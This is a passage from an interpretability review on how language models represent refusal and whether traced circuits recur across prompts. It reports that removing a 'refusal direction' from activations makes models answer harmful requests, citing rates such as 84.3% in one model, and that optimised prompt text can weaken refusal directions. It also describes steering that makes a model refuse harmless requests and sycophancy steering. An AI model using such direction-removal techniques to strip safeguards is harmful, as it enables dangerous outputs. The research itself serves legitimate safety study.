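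They then tested each direction on new requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench collection. They refused far fewer with the direction removed. Adding the direction made the models refuse many of 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

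The size of the effect varied between models. Arditi and colleagues tested models on 159 requests from another collection, HarmBench, using each developer's default instructions. Removing the direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.5% to 84.3% in Qwen 14B, but only from 0.0% to 4.4% in Llama-2 70B. Some of the replies that weren't harmful may not have been refusals either. Even so, the phrase "mediated by a single direction" describes a strong average effect that doesn't hold for every model and request.

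Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It might represent refusal, harm or danger, or something with no simple name. They computed candidate directions at several layers and token positions and kept the one that best controlled refusal in a validation set. Because they chose the direction for its effect, it need not be a good description of how the model decides whether to refuse.

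### How one direction can stand for many causes

Refusal could involve both the several dozen loosely grouped features found in Haiku and a single direction, if many causes of refusal converge on a common signal late in the computation. Comparing averages would then pick out the common signal and miss the separate causes.

A simple model makes this more exact. Suppose that for each kind of harm, the average difference from harmless requests is c + s, where c is the same for every kind and s is different for each. Let all these vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. The directions for any two kinds of harm then have a cosine similarity of

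|c|² / (|c|² + |s|²) = 1/2

so they look quite different. Averaging over n kinds leaves c intact but shrinks the specific part to a length of 1/√n. The cosine similarity between the average and the common signal is

1 / √(1 + 1/n)

which is 0.71 for one kind of harm and 0.96 for eleven. An average over a varied set of requests therefore points almost exactly along the common signal, although half of what distinguishes each kind of request from harmless ones, measured by squared length, is specific to that kind. And it contains no information about how a model gets from "bleach and ammonia" to c.

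### Results that support a common signal

The closest counterpart to the Haiku trace in open models is *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues searched for the features that mattered most to refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were common to all the categories. Intervening on these common features weakened refusal more than intervening on a category's own features, even for requests in that category.

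They also tested the order of the steps by suppressing features for harmful content. This weakened the refusal features and lowered the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. Suppressing random features had much smaller effects.

| Model | Suppression rate of refusal features | The same with random features | Fall in probability of "I" | The same with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
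| Gemma-2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

These are averages over seven categories, so they extend the evidence for a step from specific harm to refusal well beyond one request and one model. But the search may have exaggerated the common part. Yeo and colleagues considered only features that pointed in nearly the refusal direction, which would leave out a harm feature that acts on refusal indirectly. They also classed a feature as specific if it was missing from even one of the seven categories.

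Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the last token of the user's request with the last token before the reply, which comes after some formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to separate. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. At the end of the request, activations on these prompts mostly resembled those on other requests of the same harmfulness, but at the last token before the reply they mostly resembled those on requests with the same outcome. The direction for harmfulness also varied more between categories of risk than the direction for refusal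 did, as we would expect if separate harms lead to a common signal.

To get causal evidence, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it as "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model produce words of refusal without changing its assessment of the request. This suggests another explanation for the reply about yoga, which is that the model may have started to refuse and then claimed danger as an obvious reason.

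The harmfulness result has not replicated equally well in every model. In a version of the same test, Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama-3.1 8B, an initial effect disappeared when compared with equally strong steering along a random direction.

Zhao and colleagues write that models may answer a request while internally believing it to be harmful. They classified each mistaken case by whether its activations, averaged over layers, were closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. Their figures support the claim much better for one model than for the other two.

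| Model | Answered harmful requests classified as harmful | Refused harmless requests classified as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered also looked harmless in its internal representations. In those cases the failure may have come before the refusal step, because the model did not represent the request as harmful. These percentages depend on the cut-off between harmful and harmless, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be the best.

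*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the signals for harmfulness and refusal were strongest at different depths in a multilingual model. The difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests was clearest in the middle layers, peaking at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harmful–harmless difference in every layer, and its length grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. Activations often grow with depth anyway, so this growth is weaker evidence than the difference in direction.

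Different refusal vectors also appear to act through similar circuits after the layer where researchers apply them. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used three methods to produce refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects through the later layers overlapped by about 90% or more, and the circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. A random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Some overlap was likely because all the vectors acted at the same layer and served the same purpose, but an overlap this large was unlikely.

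Their work is also relevant to Haiku's graphs, which hold attention fixed. When they kept all attention scores at their ordinary values during steering, the effect of steering fell by only 8.83% across three model families. The spread of a refusal signal through the later layers therefore depends little on changes in attention, and a graph that omits these changes may miss little of that spread. The result does not cover the earlier step in which the model connects bleach with ammonia.

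### Eleven kinds of refusal

Most of this evidence concerns harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six were refusals for reasons of safety, policy or professional limits, such as refusing to help with crimes. Four were replies to requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, were beyond the model's abilities or treated it as a person. The last was mistaken refusal of harmless requests. For each kind, they computed a direction from at least 32 prompts and as many harmless ones.

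In Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities. The simple model above gives a typical similarity of 0.5 if the common and specific parts are equally large. But 10 of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from each makes them more alike.

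Steering along the different directions produced much the same behaviour. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both rates above 90%, which they describe as a single control knob. At that strength, though, the model refuses almost everything, so any differences between the directions would be hard to see. The effect was also not universal, since in Qwen the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%.

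The wording of the refusals did differ with the steering direction. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals saying emphatically that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The directions therefore encode some of the reason for a refusal as well as the decision to refuse.

The directions differed more in their effects when removed than when added. Joad and colleagues removed each direction and measured how many of the refusals in a combined set of test prompts disappeared.

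| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture worked best in all three models, which is the clearest sign that an average over varied refusals captures something they have in common. In the simple model, removing the direction for one kind of refusal would leave half of the common signal, while removing the average of 11 would leave only a twelfth. The simple model can't explain why removing the direction for one kind of refusal in Qwen eliminated 73.5% of refusals and removing the direction for another eliminated 0.9%, so the common part must contribute much more to some directions than to others.

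Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction made most safety refusals disappear but left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 for requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or addressed to the model as a person. This supports distinguishing safety refusals from refusals for lack of information. However, the finding is hard to reconcile with their results on the combined test set, where removing the direction for general safety prompts reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals. The results may differ because the sets of prompts differ. None of the 11 kinds is quite the same as a question about an unknown person, so the study has no direct counterpart to the "can't answer" circuit in Haiku.

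### Results that count against a single signal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation, rather than a comparison of averages, to search for directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found interventions that do not seem to fit the idea that all refusals depend on one late signal. If that idea were right, any successful intervention on refusal should change that signal or something after it.

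They found whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

of a set of basis vectors b at right angles to one another. If the cone is a genuine refusal cone, every direction r in it should control refusal. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though as the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone had little effect. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

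The directions in a cone could still share a common signal, because two directions at right angles can influence each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one often weakened the other. They therefore looked for *representationally independent* directions, where removing either one leaves the strength of the other almost unchanged in every layer. They found several, including some independent of the difference-of-means direction, and removing any of them still reduced refusal.

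This is difficult to explain with one signal. If an independent direction and the difference-of-means signal were steps in one chain, removing the earlier one would weaken the later one, but removing either left the other intact. A better explanation is that several signals add up and the model refuses when the total is high enough. Consistent with this, removing more of the independent directions together reduced refusal further in Gemma 2 2B. The signals must still combine somewhere, if only in the score for the first word of the reply, but that is much weaker convergence than a single direction in the middle of the model.

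It is less certain that models use all of these directions in ordinary refusals. The search optimised directions to control refusal, whether or not the model relies on them. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text added to a prompt can weaken one of the independent directions, but they had optimised the text to do so, so the result does not show that ordinary requests affect that direction. They also trained all the directions towards the same example replies, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

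The separation between harmfulness and refusal also varies. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions are closely aligned at mid-depth in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and separate most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found them nearly at right angles in every layer of a different model, but it compared harmfulness with the change that accompanies refusal, not with the refusal direction used in *HARC*. Where the two are aligned, an intervention on refusal probably also changes the representation of harm.

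Different harms remain distinguishable despite this convergence. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) computes a single refusal score from a model's activation at the last token of the prompt. It also trains a classifier on the same activation to recognise ten categories of harm. On 982 new prompts, the classifier scored 0.937 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its average was already 0.903 at the first layer, so it may rely largely on the topic of the request, which the model does not necessarily use when it refuses.

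The causes of refusal also seem to differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests and restricted the patch to the directions for moral content. In OLMo-3, the restricted patch reproduced 24% of the full patch's effect on refusal and 66% of its effect on the model's moral judgement. In Llama-3.1 8B, it reproduced 85% and 79%, respectively. Refusal thus seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo and on moral content more broadly in Llama.

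The OLMo figures come from 42 pairs of requests, and the interval for the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, so there was little refusal to explain. If the contrast with Llama is real, it is compatible with a common late signal within each model, but finding such a signal in 13 models is then not evidence that all 13 refuse for the same reasons.

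### Why control is not an explanation

Adding a refusal direction to a model's activations shows that the later layers can turn it into a refusal, but not that the model produces it on its own when it is given a harmful request. Removing the direction is more informative because it takes away something present in the ordinary run. If refusals then stop, they depended on that direction. But a refusal can depend on a direction that earlier steps produced, just as Haiku's answer "Austin" depended on Texas features that Dallas had activated.

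Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, separated these questions in Qwen2.5 7B by dividing the model at the layer where they had measured the refusal direction. Before that layer, they looked for connections that build up the *coordinate*, meaning how far the activation extends along the direction. After it, they looked for connections that carry the effect of steering to the output.

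They then ablated the connections that build up the coordinate and measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of 64 harmful prompts. A positive number means refusal is more likely than not.

| Condition | Mean log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.9 |
| Random connections ablated | 4.6 to 4.7 |
| Connections that build up the coordinate ablated | −9.7 |
| The same, with only the coordinate restored | 4.1 |
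| The same, with the layer's whole activation restored | 4.9 |

Restoring one number at each token, the coordinate along the refusal direction, recovered 94% of the loss. This is the best evidence here that the direction is more than a convenient way to control refusal, since almost everything the ablated connections contributed to refusal passed through it. The result is partly a consequence of the design, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had found these connections by removing the direction and looking for the ones that would restore it. The connections were therefore always likely to act through the coordinate. They state that the experiment does not show how the model forms the coordinate from a harmful request.

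They make the same distinction for steering. About 4% of the connections after the chosen layer carried most of the steering effect, and blocking them made steering fail completely. But these connections transmit an intervention, and an unmodified model may also refuse by other routes.

For sycophancy, their second behaviour, the researchers found a direction that controlled the behaviour well, although most of an instruction's effect lay outside it. Steering along this direction lowered the model's average score for flattering or agreeing with the user from 80.2 to 38.7. The researchers then took a model that had been told to be sycophantic and replaced only its coordinate along that direction with the value from a run in which it had been told not to be. This removed only 30% of the difference that the instructions made to the model's preferred answers. Replacing everything else in that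 layer removed 49%, and replacing the whole layer removed 81%.

The 94% for refusal measures recovery from damage that the researchers had inflicted, whereas the 30% for sycophancy measures a difference that ordinary instructions had caused. To test refusal in the same way as sycophancy, researchers would take a refused request, such as the advertisement for bleach and ammonia, and replace only its coordinate along the refusal direction with the value from a matched harmless request, such as an advertisement for bleach alone. If this removed nearly all of the difference in refusal across many such pairs, it would be good evidence that the direction carries the model's ordinary decision about whether to refuse. Explaining why the two requests had different values would still require features like those in the Haiku trace.

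## Whether the same circuit recurs when the prompt changes

Researchers can trace many prompts and count how often each part of a circuit recurs. They build a graph for each prompt and decide which nodes in different graphs count as the same. Then they either average each node's influence across the graphs or report the share of graphs that contain it.

An average can hide how often a node recurs, as with the 200 refusal graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature with an influence of 0.05 in each of ten graphs has the same average as one with an influence of 0.5 in one graph and 0 in the other nine.

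The result also depends on what counts as the same node. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland differ at their most important step if only identical features match, but they agree if features match by role, such as "the state that contains this city". Patel and colleagues matched by role when they found the bridge entity in 97 of 100 graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also matched by role when it averaged the share of influence that passed through features for whichever noun each prompt called for. But matching by role can exaggerate agreement, because it relies on labels that may be wrong or too broad.

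### One question in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs had similar structures, with groups of features that seemed to work in any language. These groups contained 27 features, and the overlap between prompts depends on how one counts it:

- active on all three prompts: 20 of 27, or 74%
- present in all three pruned graphs: 10 of 27, or 37%

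The second figure is lower because a feature must be influential as well as active to remain after pruning. Influence is relative, so a feature can drop out of one graph simply because other features are more influential there.

Requiring a feature to appear in every graph also makes the overlap look small. Half of the 20 features that were active on all three prompts survived pruning all three times. If each feature had the same chance q of surviving in each graph, independently across graphs, then q³ = 0.5 and q is about 0.79. With ten languages instead of three, only about 10% of the features would appear in every graph, although each graph would still contain about 79% of them. The share of graphs that contain a feature is therefore a better measure than whether the feature appears in all of them.

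The researchers chose these 27 features partly because they seemed multilingual, so neither percentage applies to Haiku's features in general. Interventions are better evidence of a shared mechanism. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. The replacement features had to be about four times as active as they were on the English prompt, and the strength needed was similar in all three languages.

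For a broader measure, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Features in the middle layers were much less specific to one language than those in the first and last layers.

### Ten thousand sums

Lindsey and colleagues could measure recurrence directly on the addition problems they also used to check feature labels. They charted each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They did this without pruning, so no feature could drop out of the count by falling just below a cut-off.

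The graph for 36 + 59 includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This is true of 200 of the 10,000 sums. A feature that responded to all of them and no others would recur on 2% of sums, and a researcher who traced 50 random sums would have a 36% chance of never seeing it. Even so, Haiku could use the same procedure on the other 98%, with different entries from its memorised addition table.

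The feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, so Haiku was using the feature to calculate the year.

Even when the same features recur, they may play a different role. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 promote "9" as an answer and also supply the intermediate 9 that Haiku uses to reach 27. Counting active features would not distinguish these two uses.

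### What recurs over a thousand prompts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured recurrence on a larger scale. They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt i, they kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer, which form the circuit Cᵢ. The task's shared circuit S contains every part that appears in at least half of these circuits. Then

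reuse = average over prompts of (number of parts in both S and Cᵢ) / (number of parts in Cᵢ)

The median reuse was 89% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 4% when they were single neurons. The researchers also measured the reuse of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B. The table below compares reuse with each circuit's specificity to its task. Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's, as a percentage of the task's original accuracy.

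| Parts of Gemma-2 2B | Reuse | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Sparse features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |

The large parts recur because almost every task needs them, so their high reuse reveals little about any one task. Feature reuse ranged from about 2% on some tasks to 41% on addition when a feature had to appear in half of the circuits. When it had to appear in three quarters, reuse was at most 8.4% on any task.

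Feature splitting could explain some of the low reuse. If a larger autoencoder splits a concept's single feature into three, each active on a third of the prompts, none of the three reaches the 50% threshold, even though the original feature was active on every prompt. Li and Subramani tested this with autoencoders four times as large. Of the three tasks they checked, reuse fell slightly for addition and stayed the same for the other two, so splitting does not seem to be the main cause.

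The features that recur across prompts may be the least informative. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that at least half of the prompts shared, accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

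*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a more stable core of features in Gemma-2 2B, using graphs that trace back from a probe's score. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Most features are inactive on most prompts, so this is a weak baseline. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects film reviews rather than sentiment.

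Averaging can still identify a small circuit that works on new prompts. Arora and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their average effect on subject-verb agreement, using 300 pairs of sentences for each sentence type. About 200 neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly on 40 new pairs. This is compatible with the low reuse of neurons in Gemma. Even the smallest circuits that Li and Subramani tested there contain about 2,400 neurons, so a small core may recur while the many neurons with weaker effects vary.

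### How much circuits change under resampling

We need to know how much graphs differ when nothing important has changed before we can attribute a difference between two graphs to the prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit.

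| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again at random, with repeats, from the same set | 56% |
| New sets of prompts of the same kind | 79% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 80% |

Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 56% share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 80% over at least 100 random redraws, so the average circuit here would not count as stable. The figure for paraphrases covers only two of the three tasks, because the sentences in the third were too simple to paraphrase.

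Exact measurements in GPT-2 small, made by replacing edges one at a time, show that an edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average size. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. So the effects do differ between prompts, but the approximation makes them look much less consistent than they are.

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues studied a task in which the Llama chat model had to complete a date with a later year. They changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for the removed activations. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, although their error rates were 19% and 20%. Li and Subramani likewise found that circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% when they estimated effects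 with two different methods. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% when the researchers used one of those methods for both.

These results come mostly from methods that estimate effects with gradients. The direct effects in an attribution graph are calculated exactly within the local replacement model, so they avoid the noise from estimation. But building the graphs still requires a pruning cut-off and a rule for combining prompts, and both can turn small differences in influence into different graphs.

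*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows how to allow for this variation. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a rating task in Qwen2.5 7B, the new circuit shared 74.9% of its edges with the original, by the same measure of overlap. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65% to 70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%. Rewording changed the circuit no more than choosing different examples did, so there is no reason to infer a new mechanism.

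Some of the edges that vary may also be unnecessary. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from earlier research. An ideal circuit would perform as well as the whole model, leave the rest of the model unable to do the task, and contain no redundant edges. Two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand met all three conditions. None of the four discovered in trained models met all three, and the two from GPT-2 small met none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the GPT-2 small circuit for choosing the right name, and about half from the one for choosing a later year, with little effect on how well the circuits imitated the model. Still, both circuits imitated the model better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges.

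### Telling different mechanisms apart

A difference between graphs is probably an artefact if it is no larger than the difference between two random halves of the same prompts, or if it disappears when researchers group split features together or prune less. But a difference that survives these checks doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with few edges in common can reproduce the same behaviour, because a model has so many edges that different combinations can add up to nearly the same result.

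A better test is whether a circuit found on one set of prompts also works on another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested it on other variants. They counted a circuit as failing only if it did worse by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain.

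In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 are ambiguous, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap. These proportions are not typical of tasks in general, because 101 of the pairs come from a single task about which object is in which box.

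Comparing edges would have been a poor substitute for this test, because the median edge overlap was 45% for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, 55% for those that worked in one direction and 54% for those that worked in both.

Rai and colleagues also showed that averaging can merge two mechanisms into one circuit. In Llama, a circuit for addition recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition but scored −17% on the box task, which is worse than no circuit at all. A circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks recovered 92% on addition and 70% on the box task. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the box circuit. An averaged circuit that works on every prompt is therefore not evidence of a single mechanism.

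They tried to prevent such mixing by sorting prompts into groups with similar circuits before averaging. This mostly separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs, but was not consistently better than random sorting on the others.

The average over Haiku's 200 refusal graphs could also combine several mechanisms. To find out, researchers could trace different kinds of harmful request separately and test whether the features for one kind control refusals of the others. Yeo and colleagues compared seven categories of harm in two smaller open models, and their results suggest that at least part of the mechanism is shared.

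## How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

A trace of a single prompt may describe a mechanism that the model uses on few other prompts, and an average over many prompts may blend several mechanisms. Researchers disagree about which risk is worse, partly because they disagree about what a case study is for.

### Finding a mechanism and testing it

Lindsey and colleagues think the hardest part of explaining a model is often coming up with the right hypothesis. A simpler tool than tracing, such as a probe, may then be enough to test it. But training can produce mechanisms that nobody anticipates, and researchers who only test their own guesses will miss these. Guessing can also be slow. If each guess takes a week to test and the twentieth is right, finding the answer takes 20 weeks. Tracing requires an expensive transcoder, but once it is built, a trained researcher can sometimes spot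 the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes.

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and call qualitative investigations "ultimately the best judge of a method's value". Olah and Jermyn make a similar argument from the history of science in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that took many decades to lead to quantitative tools such as white blood cell counts.

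Of the three behaviours, rhyming gives this argument the most support. The researchers expected Haiku to improvise but found "rabbit" at the line break. Later studies of planning in open models took their definitions and tests from that finding. For recall and refusal, studies of many prompts came first. Yang and colleagues had tested both hops in LLaMA-2, and Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction, before anyone traced either behaviour in Haiku. The traces added details, such as the separate "say a capital" group, to existing hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues believe they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this belief subjective because they neither registered hypotheses in advance nor ran a blinded comparison.

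A collection of discoveries is also a poor measure of how often a method misleads. A better test is to apply the method where the right answer is already known, as Goodfire, an interpretability company outside Anthropic, did in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

Maar and colleagues object that the evidence for planning in Haiku consists of "a small number of persuasive examples" from one model. They argue that outsiders cannot reproduce it because the model is proprietary and the method is complex. They instead steered 23 open models with a much simpler technique and published the code and data.

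The small number of examples does little to weaken the claim that planning exists in Haiku, since one well-tested case is enough. It matters for claims about frequency, which Lindsey and colleagues also make. In their introduction, for example, they describe Haiku as "routinely" using several internal reasoning steps.

The closed model is a more serious problem. Nobody outside Anthropic can discover an error in the Haiku experiments, and the follow-up on Claude Opus 4.6 also came from Anthropic. This justifies somewhat less confidence in the details, but not dismissing them.

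In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen care less about the number of examples than about the kind of evidence. They accept only causal evidence of planning, which they credit the Haiku study with providing, and reject claims based on reading a future word from a model's activations. This standard is right for claims about what a model uses, but some interventions are more informative than others. Swapping in activations from another ordinary run, at their normal strength, is better evidence of what the model normally does than amplifying features to several times their usual values, as Hanna and Ameisen did with couplets.

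### Mechanisms and statistics in medicine

Medical researchers have faced a similar choice for much longer. Russo and Williamson (2007) argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that causal claims in medicine rest on both statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism. Statistics can show that the supposed cause changes how often the effect occurs, and a mechanism explains how it could.

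Statistical evidence and evidence of a mechanism each guard against a weakness in the other. A statistical link between coffee and heart disease could arise because coffee drinkers smoke more. A real mechanism may make no overall difference because something offsets it. Exercise burns calories, but people who exercise may also eat more.

The main objection is that requiring a mechanism can delay a correct conclusion. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because he could not offer a mechanism they found credible. Broadbent's *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes a "black box" stance, the view that epidemiologists should draw causal conclusions without worrying about mechanisms, and argues that demanding the mechanism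 first is a mistake. A defender of Russo and Williamson could reply that their thesis is about when a causal claim is established, and that doctors may reasonably act before then.

Removing the refusal direction reduces refusals in many models, and this can be done without knowing how a model computes the direction. But without the mechanism, it is hard to predict where the intervention will fail, as it largely did in Llama-2 70B. The Dallas trace does describe a mechanism, but the route through Texas may be active and still make little difference to how often Haiku answers "Austin", because the shortcut leads to the same answer.

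The comparison with medicine is inexact in two ways. First, an accuracy rate is not equivalent to a clinical statistic, because it counts how often the effect occurs without measuring the supposed cause. Second, an intervention repeated over many prompts is much closer to a clinical statistic, but it avoids the main weakness of medical statistics. A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a change to one feature, whereas a doctor cannot see how the same patient would have fared without the treatment. The result therefore cannot be explained by hidden differences between two groups, as it can in medicine. This gives researchers much less reason to demand a mechanism before accepting that something is a cause. They still need one to know whether the intervention resembles the model's ordinary operation and which other prompts the result is likely to cover.

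### Single patients in neuropsychology

Cognitive neuropsychologists infer how the healthy mind works from the abilities that brain damage destroys or spares. Much of their early evidence came from individual patients. *The Value of Patient Registries to Advance Basic and Translational Research* cites "Tan", whose case helped show that language depends more on one side of the brain, and H.M., whose case showed that the medial temporal lobes are necessary for memories of facts and events.

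*The case for single-patient studies* (Caramazza and McCloskey, 1988) argues for studying patients individually rather than averaging over groups. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have different underlying damage, so their average may describe neither of them. Researchers can find out whether the damage is the same only by testing each patient thoroughly, and after that it is unclear what the average adds.

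One objection to relying on a single patient is that the patient may be unusual. People differ in age, education and intelligence, and nobody can reproduce a lesion in someone else to check the result. Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, relied on the assumption that healthy people share the same basic cognitive system. If they don't, we may learn little about anyone else from one patient's pattern of errors.

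*Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology* (Schwartz and Dell, 2010) recommends a middle course. In a *case series*, researchers give the same tests to a sample of related patients, keep the individual results and try to explain why they differ. Some patterns appear only in a case series. When naming things, some people with aphasia, a language disorder, make almost only semantic errors, such as "cat" for "dog", while others mostly produce nonwords. If researchers looked only at these individuals, the errors would seem to come from separate processes.

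A series of 21 patients suggested a different explanation from the one drawn from single cases. Mildly affected patients made mainly semantic errors and severely affected ones produced many nonwords, so the same kind of damage could cause both patterns, depending on its severity. A larger series then included patients who named things poorly but produced far fewer nonwords than their severity predicted. These exceptions led the researchers to revise their theory again.

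Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gradation when Qwen-3 models had to choose between "a" and "an". The smallest models seldom had active features for the planned noun. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these features when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. Across the whole series, planning looks like an ability that develops gradually, but someone who traced one prompt in the smallest model and one in the largest might have concluded that only the larger one plans.

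Case series also suggest a better way to choose which prompts to trace. Schwartz and Dell note that researchers tend to reserve intensive testing for patients who depart from the trend. Researchers could similarly swap the bridge entity in a thousand two-hop questions, then trace those where the answer did not change to match.

Even a large sample needs to be chosen carefully. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, stress that the choice of sample, including how similar its members are, limits the theoretical claims it can support. For example, Patel and colleagues' 100 graphs are all for questions about capitals.

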